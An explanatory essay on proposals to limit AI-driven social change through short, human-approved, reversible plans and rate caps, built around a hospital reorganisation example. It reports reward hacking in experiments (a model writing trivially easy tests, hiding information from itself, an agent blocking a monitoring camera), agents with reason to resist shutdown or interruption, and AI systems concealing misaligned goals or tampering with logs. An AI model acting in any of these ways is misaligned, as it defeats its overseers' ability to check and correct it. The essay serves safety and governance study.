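# Limiting the Pace of AI-Driven Social Change with Short, Revisable Plans

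## The proposal and the argument for it

A family of proposals in AI safety and governance would let advanced AI act on society only through short plans that people choose and can undo, and would limit how fast all these plans together may change society. The concern is that AI systems may become able to redesign a health service or a tax code much faster than anyone can work out what the redesign will do over twenty years. People would therefore leave the long-term goal open and decide on one step at a time, looking at the effects of each before deciding on the next.

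Computer scientists, economists and forecasters have each proposed parts of the scheme, but no single author has proposed all of it. Their reasons often differ, and the parts are not always compatible.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a country has 200 public hospitals with a total of 40,000 beds, and its health ministry wants AI to reorganise them one year at a time. By law, no more than 2,000 beds (5 per cent) may close, move or change use in a year.

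In January several AI systems from different companies draft plans for the year. Each draft must list the changes hospital by hospital, give their cost, forecast waiting times, deaths and staffing for the end of the year, and explain how to reverse the changes. Other AI systems search the drafts for faults. In February a board of doctors, officials and patients reads the drafts alongside the criticisms and picks one, or sends them all back. Say it picks a plan that moves stroke care out of twelve small hospitals into four regional centres, which affects 900 beds. From March, AI systems with narrow jobs carry out the plan. One redraws the ambulance routes and another rewrites the staff rotas, each with its own budget and a date when its authority ends. The twelve old wards stay equipped, and their staff keep a right to return for eighteen months.

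In November, auditors compare the results with the forecast. Stroke deaths have fallen nationally, as the plan predicted, but have risen in two mountain districts where the ambulance journey is now too long. The board reopens the wards there, and the following January's drafts start from the corrected map.

In each planning cycle, AI systems propose plans, people choose one, AI systems and staff carry it out, and people review the result before the next cycle begins. The cycle closely follows a pattern that Eric Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* borrows from how large institutions already run ambitious projects.

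### The four conditions

The hospital case contains four conditions, which are easy to run together:

- Short horizon. A planning horizon is how far into the future a planner counts the consequences of its actions. For the AI systems in the example it ends with the year.
- Human choice. No plan goes ahead until people who understand it have picked it.
- Reversibility. Every step is a reversible step, meaning a change that people can undo within a stated time and at a stated cost. Here the time is eighteen months and the cost is that of keeping twelve empty wards ready.
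- Rate cap. There is an upper limit on how much some measured quantity may change in one planning cycle, in this case 2,000 beds.

An AI system that writes short plans can still have a long horizon. If its objective concerns the hospitals of 2050, it will favour whichever plan for next year best prepares for 2050.

Each condition can hold while the other three fail. If only the short horizon holds, AI systems whose only objective is this year's budget could sell half the hospital sites within a month without asking anyone, because that objective gives no weight to next year's patients. If only human choice holds, a fully informed parliament could vote for a thirty-year plan that starts with the demolition of eighty hospitals. If only reversibility holds, an AI system with thirty-year aims could switch every hospital to new admission rules overnight without asking anyone, as long as staff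 could restore the old rules the next morning.

The rate cap alone does not prevent a large change made slowly. An AI system pursuing a thirty-year objective could demolish 2,000 beds' worth of buildings every year without consulting anyone or breaching the cap, and half the beds would be gone in ten years. Adding human choice does not rule this out, because a board could approve a 5 per cent cut ten years running, and so lose half the country's beds, without ever voting on the total. This is called drift, a large change made up of small steps that were each accepted.

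### Who holds which part

Researchers have studied several ways to give AI systems short horizons. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method under which an AI system optimises only its next step. Other work examines time-bounded agents, AI systems whose objective gives no weight to anything after a fixed time. Other proposals leave important choices to people. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* has people direct a collection of AI systems that separately propose, criticise and carry out plans. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023), would have an AI system obtain a person's informed approval before any consequential action. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term future, makes a case for revisability. It recommends making new global institutions explicitly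 temporary and slowing any runaway process in which AI improves AI.

The most precise argument for a rate cap comes from economics. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is a cap that is revised as evidence arrives. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that deliberately capping the rate of AI progress may ease the pressure on society to adapt. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, combines a cap on growth with arrangements for reversing growth that has already happened.

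These authors cap different things. Koh and Sanguanmoo limit the scale of a technology, Genewein and colleagues have AI progress in mind, and the *AI 2040* scenario limits economic growth to one doubling a year, still far faster than anything in history. None of these is social change itself, so any working version of the proposal would have to pick a measurable proxy for it. The hospital case makes that look easier than it is, because beds are easy to count.

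### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for the proposal runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can foresee the effects of advanced AI on society far ahead.
2. People can judge a plan if its important effects fall within one short cycle.
3. When a step goes wrong, the error shows within the cycle, before the next step builds on it.
4. People can then undo the step.
5. A long series of small steps, each corrected in this way, keeps society on an acceptable course.
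6. Someone can enforce the cap on everyone whose actions matter.

Conclusion: advanced AI should act on society only through short, chosen, reversible plans under a rate cap.

The premises establish that the method would work, but not that its benefits outweigh its harms. Some patients whom a faster reform would have saved will die during the slow one.

Premise 1 is probably the easiest to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Its example is the rule that decides how closely to watch an AI model by the amount of computation used to train it. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, which may make the rule a poorer guide. If a rule for classifying AI systems can become outdated while it is still in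 force, a twenty-year forecast of what AI will do to hospitals deserves little trust. But rapid improvement is also a problem for the proposal. The systems that draft next January's hospital plans may be much more capable than the ones whose work the board has just reviewed, so last year's good results are weaker evidence than they seem.

Premise 2 has some experimental support. Farquhar and colleagues gave an AI model coding problems for which it first wrote the tests and then the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sequence, taught the model to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its score on independent tests was low. Their method instead rewards each step separately, using an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later in place of the later results. The resulting model had a lower measured score but wrote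 better programs. So short-sighted training can remove a kind of trick that the overseer would never have spotted. But it relies more on the overseer's judgement of single steps, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that very long or very consequential steps are also very hard to evaluate. A year of hospital reform is a far larger step than any in a coding exercise. An AI system trained this way also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

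Premise 3 looks like the weakest of the six, and it faces two different objections. The first is delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. A hospital plan that cuts training posts for surgeons would save money by November and produce a shortage of surgeons eight years later, and no annual review would catch it. The second is concealment. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might recognise this about itself and hide it until it no longer needed to. People would then have no "reliable, fast feedback process" for the errors that matter most. Longer cycles would help with the surgeon shortage, but not with an AI system that behaves well for as long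 as anyone is checking.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that premise 4 is false, at least for technology itself, but still arrive at a rate cap. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm and its regulator learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. Each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control, using only its own information, and sets that as the cap. The firm pays nothing to scale up to the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in.

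Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other scheme of taxes or limits in their model does better in the worst case, whatever the firm knows or wants (within the assumptions about its appetite for risk). Roughly, if a firm is keener on the technology than society but still chooses to hold back, it has a reason that society would share. Going slowly is worthwhile here because of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If bad news arrives while the technology is still small, it can at least stay small.

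This argument supports a cap, but a weaker proposal than the one in the hospital case. The cap makes the worst case as good as it can be, but that case could still be bad, so the argument does not establish premise 5. It also assumes premise 6, because the firm in the model cannot break the limit.

### Pauses, ceilings and lasting values

A pause is a rate cap set at zero. The ministry would adopt no AI plans until some date or until some condition was met, and the country would learn only by waiting, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms. Under a positive cap it would also learn by doing, but it would bear whatever harm the small steps cause. Schulman proposed informed approval as another option for people who had heard mainly about pausing, and he called his own idea "deeply flawed" too.

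A ceiling on capability limits what AI systems can do. Anthony Aguirre argues for one in *Keep The Future Human*. He thinks scientists and doctors should have powerful AI tools with guaranteed limits on their scope, and that nobody should build a general AI that could replace them. He grants that cures will take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback. The rate cap doesn't limit capability, so the hospital drafts could come from a system more capable than every minister and doctor in the country. Drexler says that arbitrarily capable AI could in principle fill any role in the open agency model. Because a ceiling doesn't limit speed, thousands of modest AI tools, each well under the ceiling, could reorganise all 200 hospitals in a month.

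The proposal also differs from the older ambition of writing lasting values into an AI system and then letting it act on them. Drexler objects that people might get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant AI. An essay on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the alternative of "act-based" agents, which serve what their users want in the short term, and argues that such agents tolerate certain errors well. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed, whereas a definition of a good health service would have to work when applied literally for decades. The board in the hospital case can do without such a definition, but it still needs some standard for its November review. That standard depends on the values of people who live in the society that the plans are changing.

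### Two senses of stability

Keeping a limited pace of change stable depends partly on dynamic stability, which means that errors shrink from one planning cycle to the next. Let $e_t$ be the number of avoidable deaths, in hundreds, that the reorganisation is causing at the end of year $t$, and suppose that each round of review and new planning multiplies it by a factor $a$, so that $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$. With $a = 0.5$, an error of 8 falls to 4 and then to 2. With $a = 1.2$, it grows to 9.6 and then to about 11.5. The rate cap does not fix $a$ and can even raise it. If repairing a mistake requires moving 3,000 beds and the law allows only 2,000, the cap delays the repair, even though it also kept the original mistake small.

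Correction may also fail altogether if change is too fast. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of how rapid AI adoption could destabilise an economy, derives an "explosive threshold" for the growth of AI and recommends compulsory evaluations and staged deployment to stay below it. This argument for a cap rests on dynamic stability, and it would hold even if everyone could foresee the effects of AI perfectly.

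A rate cap is politically stable if those bound by it continue to comply. If a neighbouring country without a cap halved its hospital waiting lists in a year, voters would ask why theirs were still long, and the minister could raise the limit with a short bill. Schulman expects "a lot of pressure" to drop the approval requirement because it slows things down.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result is partly reassuring here. When the technology can take only finitely many levels, their adaptive cap is the only policy with the best worst case that never gives a regulator reason to abandon it partway, even if the regulator isn't bound by its earlier promises. But they assume a single regulator that wants what society wants and has no rivals, so the result doesn't account for the neighbouring country. Neither kind of stability guarantees the other, either. A ministry could keep to a cap under which $a$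 is 1.2, and a cap under which $a$ is 0.5 could be dropped after the next election.

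## Limiting how far ahead an AI plans

People who ask for AI with a short horizon may mean a short task, a short reward period or a short planning horizon. Task length is how long a job takes, such as the two days a human planner might need to redraw one district's ambulance routes. The reward period applies during reinforcement learning, when developers let a system act and strengthen whatever led to reward. It is the stretch of later results that counts for or against each action. The planning horizon is how far ahead the finished system plans.

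A short task can serve a distant goal, as it did for the planner concerned with the hospitals of 2050. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives another example. A company trains a chatbot on short conversations to refuse help with building a bomb, and it wants the chatbot to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. The reward period lasts only minutes, but the company hopes to instil a concern for what happens a decade later.

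A system has reason to seize control for later use only if it plans far ahead. But developers directly control only the system's tasks and the period over which it is rewarded, and they have to hope that these limit how far ahead it plans.

### An objective that ends

The usual objective in reinforcement learning has no end. The agent maximises

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

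where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Being switched off costs such an agent every reward it would have earned afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and one unit of reward per step, the future is worth 1,000 units, so lowering the risk of an immediate switch-off by one percentage point is worth ten steps of work.

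David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed giving the agent a clock and an objective that stops at a fixed time $T$:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(s_t, a_t).$$

This is a time-bounded utility function. One might expect an agent whose preferences depend on the clock to undo at noon what it planned at nine. It doesn't, because at every moment it ranks the remaining futures just as it ranked them at the start. Its best plan comes from working backwards. If $V_t(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from time $t$ on, then $V_T(s) = 0$ and

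$$V_t(s) = \max_a \big[\, r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\, V_{t+1}(s') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. Designers can also join such objectives end to end, say laundry until noon and ironing until one.

An agent like this has no incentive either to keep running after $T$ or to stop. To make it stop, davidad adds a shutdown timer, which imposes a large penalty at time $T$ unless the agent has already shut down. If every reward before then lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the agent's conduct can change the total of these rewards by at most $B = T(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. The penalty is $KB$, with $K > 1$.

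To prove that this works, suppose the agent's best plan leaves it running at time $T$ with probability $q$. That plan earns at most $T r_{\max} - qKB$. A plan that is certain to end in shutdown earns at least $T r_{\min}$. The best plan can't do worse than that, so $qKB \le B$, and therefore $q \le 1/K$. With $K = 100$, the agent shuts down on time with probability at least 99 per cent. The proof assumes that a plan certain to end in shutdown exists and that the agent finds the best plan.

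Earlier researchers looked for an agent that would neither resist its off switch nor try to get someone to press it, and reportedly gave up. A timer avoids this problem because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. But a timer gives people much less control than an off switch would. A hospital planning system with a timer set for 31 December has a reason to resist a board that wants to stop it in June, because it would lose half a year of reward.

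The strength of that reason depends on how long the agent would need to protect itself. davidad's example is a robot that folds laundry with a horizon of ten minutes. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But if it can make itself safe from interruption in two minutes, doing so uses a fifth of its folding time and is worthwhile once the risk of a premature shutdown exceeds 20 per cent ($8 > 10(1-p)$ when $p > 0.2$). This calculation assumes that an interruption would lose all ten minutes of work. If interruptions came halfway through on average, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

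In general, the threshold is roughly the time the system needs to protect itself divided by its planning horizon. For a system that plans a year ahead and needs two days to protect itself, the threshold is about half a per cent. So a time limit that seems strict to a legislator may still leave the system with an incentive to protect itself.

### Renewing an agent every few days

davidad made the timer part of a larger scheme, the Open Agency Architecture, which takes many of its ideas from Drexler's open agency model. As davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sets it out, people and AI systems first write a formal model of the world and a list of outcomes that any plan must avoid. AI then searches for a plan, and a checking program proves limits on what the plan can do within the model. After people have reviewed the results, they deploy a top-level agent, which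 hands out small jobs to narrow agents.

Every agent has a time limit. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, suggests a week for the top-level agent and a minute for the narrow ones. When a narrow agent's minute is up, the top-level agent automatically decides whether to start another. When the top-level agent's week is up, human operators decide whether to deploy it again or delete it and go back to the modelling stage. In the hospital case, the agent that coordinates the move of stroke care would stop every Sunday night, and the stroke centres would get no more instructions from it until someone had reviewed the week's results and approved another week.

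The advantage is that if operators stop paying attention, the agent stops when its time runs out. Operators could also shorten the period as agents become more capable. But training has to treat each week separately. If developers reward the first week's agent for what happens in the second week, that agent gains from being redeployed, and its planning horizon covers both weeks even though the timer still runs out on Sunday.

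davidad has suggested a period of days for the top-level agent, but his original draft let the founding coalition choose "some number of decades". A few weeks is much easier to defend. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad hopes a rough list of forbidden outcomes could keep people safe for a few weeks, much as a listener can protect their hearing by keeping the volume under 80 decibels without understanding music. They think relying on such a list for decades could be risky. davidad now calls the draft largely outdated and has moved on to a successor programme, Safeguarded AI. Formal checking is another obstacle. When Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023, researchers could do it for agents trained by reinforcement learning only in simple environments.

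### Ways around the timer

The laundry robot may share its world with agents that plan for decades. One of them could offer to help fold the laundry now in return for something that benefits it later. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed this out, and davidad conceded the point. The long-lived agent could be an ordinary firm, such as one that supplies AI to hospitals and wants next year's contract. The timer avoids the new motives for long-term power that an endless objective creates, but it does not remove motives that come from the task or the surroundings. For example, an agent rewarded for imitating a company director would pursue the director's ten-year plans.

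A time-bounded agent also has no reason to put time bounds on the systems it builds. If a program that runs forever would help the agent fold shirts slightly sooner, the agent would write it. davidad suggested, for a related problem, that an agent which has done its task as well as possible should then prefer whatever uses the least energy. This would discourage only successors that don't help with the task. To prevent useful ones, someone has to deny the agent the means to launch other systems, which limits its permissions rather than how far ahead it plans.

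A subtler difficulty arises when the agent is unsure that its scheduled shutdown will work. Suppose it puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. With $K = 1{,}000$, the expected penalty is $0.1B$, a tenth of what was at stake in the task, so it may be worth building a second machine to make sure the first one is off. davidad's answer was that the agent doesn't need this precaution if some plan shuts it down with certainty. Critics replied that a careful reasoner is never certain of anything physical. His fallback was to keep the penalty modest. With $K = 10$, the expected penalty falls to $0.001B$, but the proof then guarantees shutdown with a probability of only 90 per cent. An agent that finishes its work with half the day left would also still try to reduce that $0.001B$, because it has nothing better to do. This looks like a real trade-off that no choice of $K$ removes.

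All of this applies to an agent that maximises the objective its designers wrote down. Training only approximates such an agent. A network could behave as if its objective ended at $T$ in every situation its training covered, but behave quite differently elsewhere. davidad's reply is the formal check, which would reject a dangerous plan whatever goal lay behind it. Without that check, researchers would have to test how far ahead a trained system plans, and they disagree about what to expect.

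### Short-horizon AI under human strategy

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, are optimistic that an AI rewarded for each task separately won't sacrifice its score on one task to raise its scores on later ones. They imagine an AI programmer that is trained with a reward whenever its code passes a test and that later, in use, also writes the tests. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and get high scores from then on. They think it wouldn't, because training never rewarded the total score. They also note that a language model could make its own text very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, after a few bad predictions at the start. GPT-3, which was trained to predict one fragment of text at a time, didn't do this.

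Their larger argument is about whether long horizons are worth having. For AI to take control from people, they say, it isn't enough that some powerful AI has long-term goals. In several important fields, only AI with long-term goals must be powerful. Otherwise people with short-horizon AI to help them could hold their own. Barak and Edelman doubt that this second condition holds, for several reasons:

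- Forecasts get worse with distance. Beyond some point an elaborate weather model does no better than a seasonal average, and they expect the same of business and politics.
- Distant rewards are hard to learn from. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, about 37 per cent of hundred-step attempts survive, but only about one thousand-step attempt in 23,000.
- Leaders don't seem to need exceptional powers of reasoning. On Swedish army entrance tests, the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored about 1.2.

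They therefore recommend AI advisers that explain each decision by its effect on something measurable, while people set the strategy. The alternative is an AI chief executive whose strategy succeeds only if the board follows it blindly for years.

If Barak and Edelman are right, a health ministry loses little by limiting its AI to short-term plans, and a rival without such a rule gains little. But the Swedish scores are weak evidence. Companies choose chief executives for many qualities, and critics cited a study of the same data that found more able chief executives running larger firms, although the effect was modest. The comparison with weather is also doubtful, because wealth and technology accumulate, whereas weather returns to its averages. Someone who has spent ten years acquiring land and allies will be well placed in the eleventh even without a good forecast.

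Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted much of their essay but described two ways developers could end up with long-horizon systems without wanting long-range planning.

Training an AI not to tamper with its results can lengthen its planning horizon. Developers can reward an AI programmer for code that looks good to a reviewer, or for the results when the code runs. Results are the better guide, so competition favours using them. But rewarding results also rewards code that hides faults, fakes user reports or alters logs. If someone discovers the tampering months later, labels it as bad behaviour and adds it to the training data, some systems might stop tampering, but others might start caring about what people will discover months later. That is a longer planning horizon than anyone intended, and each round of correction then favours tampering that takes longer to find. Christiano's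 "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance of serious trouble with this kind of tampering if developers kept to roughly the methods of the time.

The other mechanism is deception. Suppose a system acquires a long-term goal during training. Whatever the goal is, the system serves it best by performing well, so that training doesn't change the goal. Many long-term goals therefore lead to good performance, but very few short-term ones do, and training may settle on a long-term goal because there are more of them. Christiano estimated a 25 per cent chance that this becomes a serious problem early enough to matter and that simple remedies won't fix it.

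Edelman replied that dishonest systems, like dishonest employees, do much of their harm to their employers, who therefore have reason to look for the cause. He added that deception would have to appear in nearly every system to refute the claim that powerful short-horizon AI is possible. That seems a fair defence of the claim, but it is less help to a ministry that has bought one system and can't tell whether it is deceptive.

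Christiano's tampering story also raises a problem for the planning cycle. If the hospital auditors discover in the third year that the first year's waiting times were false, and the supplier trains the next model on that discovery, the supplier is rewarding results over three years. A ministry that wants short horizons would have to show the audit to the people who choose the next plan but keep it out of the training data.

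### Training without later results

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, keeps later results out by design. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. MONA adjusts it according to

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t),$$

where $A$ is the overseer's approval. If a trick needs preparation now and pays off later, training doesn't reinforce the preparation unless the overseer approves of it.

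Besides the coding exercise, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on two other kinds of trick. In a two-step loan review, a language model under ordinary training learned to pass itself hidden information about an applicant that it was not supposed to use. In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. Its designers wanted it to push in only one, so a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

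The camera result is most relevant to the hospital case, because blocking the camera is a small version of falsifying the November figures. But the language-model experiments had only two steps each, while a year of reform has many thousands. A sensible overseer will also let last year's results influence this year's approvals, so some of the pressure that MONA removes will return through the overseer's judgement. It returns more slowly that way, and the overseer can at least ask why a step is there.

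Another dispute is whether short horizons are enough for the most important work. Carlsmith concludes that much safety research, such as looking for bugs, running experiments and testing security, doesn't require AI with long-term goals. He also argues that short-horizon AI can serve long-term human aims. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes one step at a time and pursues only the reward for each proposal. If the person can recognise a good next step, even without being able to think of one, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion.

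Limiting how far ahead an AI plans depends on people being able to recognise good steps, and Carlsmith grants that some tasks may be too hard for people to check. He also grants that developers may be unable to make a system short-sighted even if they try, that others could easily turn such a system into a long-term planner, and that training directly on long-term goals may work better. He thinks people may well train long-horizon systems anyway. Companies want to be profitable next year, and they will pay for AI that pursues that goal.

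### Forbidding long-term planners

If companies have that incentive, a voluntary preference for short horizons won't hold by itself. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes banning developers from building "long-term planning agents", systems that plan over a long period far more effectively than people can. It also proposes that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen and colleagues argue that if such an agent maximises reward and knows that people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process when it gets the chance. Tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent.

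Under the ban, a regulator doesn't have to determine how far ahead a finished system plans, which is a real advantage given the disagreements above. But the regulator still has to decide which projects the ban covers. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, observes that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific test, the amount of computation used in training, and that this overlooks what agents gain from the computation they use while running.

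Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very little risk, agents may take $T$. Regulators can count actions without knowing anything about an agent's goals, so the rule is much easier to apply than a limit on planning horizons. In its simplest form, though, the limit can drift upward. Each extension looks safe because the last one was, and after a few thousand extensions the agent is running for longer than anyone would have approved at the start. The rule also needs a definition of one action, since "send the new rota to all 200 hospitals" could easily count as one.

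### What a limit in hours would mean now

The best-known measurements of how much AI agents can do on their own come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a "50%-time horizon", the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert takes, not the time the AI spends. The figure doesn't measure how far ahead the AI plans.

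The length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has risen very fast. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The increase from o3's 110 minutes to a working week is roughly twentyfold and took under two years.

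These are mostly tasks that a computer can check. Models have done less well on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results fit Barak and Edelman's division of labour fairly well, at least for now.

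Estimated lengths also vary greatly between types of task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, requiring success 80 per cent of the time. For the best models of September 2026, the chart-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about twelve minutes. Even on METR's tasks, the lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, though it hardly changed the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't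 mean equal progress.

Suppose a law said that no AI agent may work for more than eight hours between human decisions. If the limit means eight hours on the clock, an agent that does a week of human work in an afternoon complies, and so do a thousand such agents running at once. If it means work that would take a person eight hours, the regulator has to specify which tasks and what success rate to use, and the same model might pass or fail depending on those choices.

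A fixed limit would also become more permissive every year without anyone amending it. A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year. METR doesn't measure how quickly an agent could protect itself from interruption, but if that time shrank at the same rate, the laundry robot's two minutes would become twelve seconds within a year, and the risk of shutdown at which self-protection becomes worthwhile would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. To keep that risk at 20 per cent, the robot's ten-minute horizon would have to shrink to one minute after a year and six seconds after two, which is less time than it takes to fold a shirt and far less than it takes to reorganise stroke care.

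A regulator could revise the number as measurements come in, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator revises its cap. The regulator could also rely less on time limits. Kolly and Segerie describe other bounds for the narrow agents in davidad's scheme. Each agent would work only within a particular part of its surroundings, and several independently built agents would have to agree before anything happened, as with triplicate flight controls in aircraft. An agent that can change ambulance routes in two districts and nothing else is easier to contain than one that has access to the whole health service for a few days.

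## Leaving the choice of plan to people

Someone still has to decide what an agent should do within its limits. In the hospital case, the board decides. The board really chooses only if its members understand the plan, have time to examine it, can refuse it without causing a disaster, and can compare it with alternatives from more than one source.

### Separating planning from action

Drexler based the open agency model on how people use language models. A model can write many answers to the same request, and its users discard most of them. Plans for building a factory or developing a drug could be produced the same way. People would give a goal and a budget to several planning systems, and other systems would compare and criticise the resulting plans. Separate agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while independent monitors checked their work. Drexler proposed this model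 in reply to a common picture in AI safety, in which one powerful agent pursues its own goals by making and carrying out plans that nobody else can read.

Because the goal is part of a request, people can change it by rewording the request, whereas a single agent might defend its goal. The planners also have to write out their plans for other systems to follow, and people can often read them too. Drexler suggests that a poor explanation is a good reason to reject a plan. If a planner slipped in a step for its own benefit, the critics would have to miss that step and an unrelated agent would have to carry it out.

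The essay is less clear about how much people choose. In it, people select plans "with the aid of" AI evaluators, and readers disagreed about what this meant. One thought people would decide every step, and objected that such an organisation would be too slow to compete or to stop a hostile AI. Another replied that an AI model could judge whether each plan fitted the users' preferences, so the whole process could run at machine speed. The first reader then dropped the point about speed. But the hospital board is there mainly to choose, and if a model predicts which plan the board would like and the agents start work, the board has made no choice, even if the prediction is right.

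The first reader's other objection was harder to answer. Even if every AI system in the arrangement is honest, each part of the arrangement benefits from a larger budget, so the whole may drift towards plans that spend more. The reply was that lies leave a record and people stop using a model they catch lying. That addresses dishonest plans, but a plan can favour its author without containing any lies.

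### Informed approval

Schulman worried that AI-run companies would decide faster than companies run by people, and that competition would then push businesses, and perhaps armies and governments, to leave more decisions to AI. He calls his remedy a "leash", though the AI system would enforce it on itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, the system would have to explain to a person its reasons and the action's benefits and drawbacks. Clicking "OK" would not be enough, and the system might have to teach the person the background first and then quiz them on it.

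He argued that developers could start on this now, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password is also harder to trick. He thought the most serious flaw was that every occupation would press regulators to require human approval for its own work, and the resulting rules would remove much of the benefit of AI. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He expected companies to resist the requirement. They would push for fewer approvals while threatened occupations pushed for more, and neither would have much reason to care whether the people giving approval understand what they are approving.

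The quiz has a weakness that Schulman didn't mention. If the AI system writes the questions, a doctor who gets full marks has shown only that she understands the system's account of the plan. If the system overlooked the long ambulance journeys from the mountain districts, its quiz would leave them out too. The critics in Drexler's proposal could write the questions instead, which seems better than using either proposal alone.

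Approvals also take time. Suppose the agents carrying out the stroke plan take 40 consequential actions a day and each informed approval takes half an hour. That is 20 hours of work a day, enough to occupy two or three people. If the agents become ten times faster, the ministry needs about 25 people, or the original staff has only three minutes for each approval.

### What reviewers miss

Experiments suggest that even specialists often accept wrong advice when they think it comes from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct answer about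 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20 per cent of the time, the middle group 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Since the researchers chose the suggestions, the result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2023. Errors were frequent, at nearly one in three, and a board that sees one bad plan in fifty would probably be less alert. However, it would have weeks to read each plan and the written criticisms.

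Adding a person to an AI system can also make decisions worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. So as the planners improve, the hospital board's judgement may well reduce the quality of the plans by more. The case for keeping the board would then have to rest on its right to decide, or on the risk that the planners have the wrong goals.

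AI systems used as critics might catch what people miss, but the evidence is mixed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. Months later, Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and a second AI agent as chief executive, and the business in its own offices improved substantially. A business with the same setup at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models would probably do better, but an AI supervisor that copes with friendly colleagues may still fail when people try to exploit it, as hospital suppliers would.

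### Reviewing at the right moment

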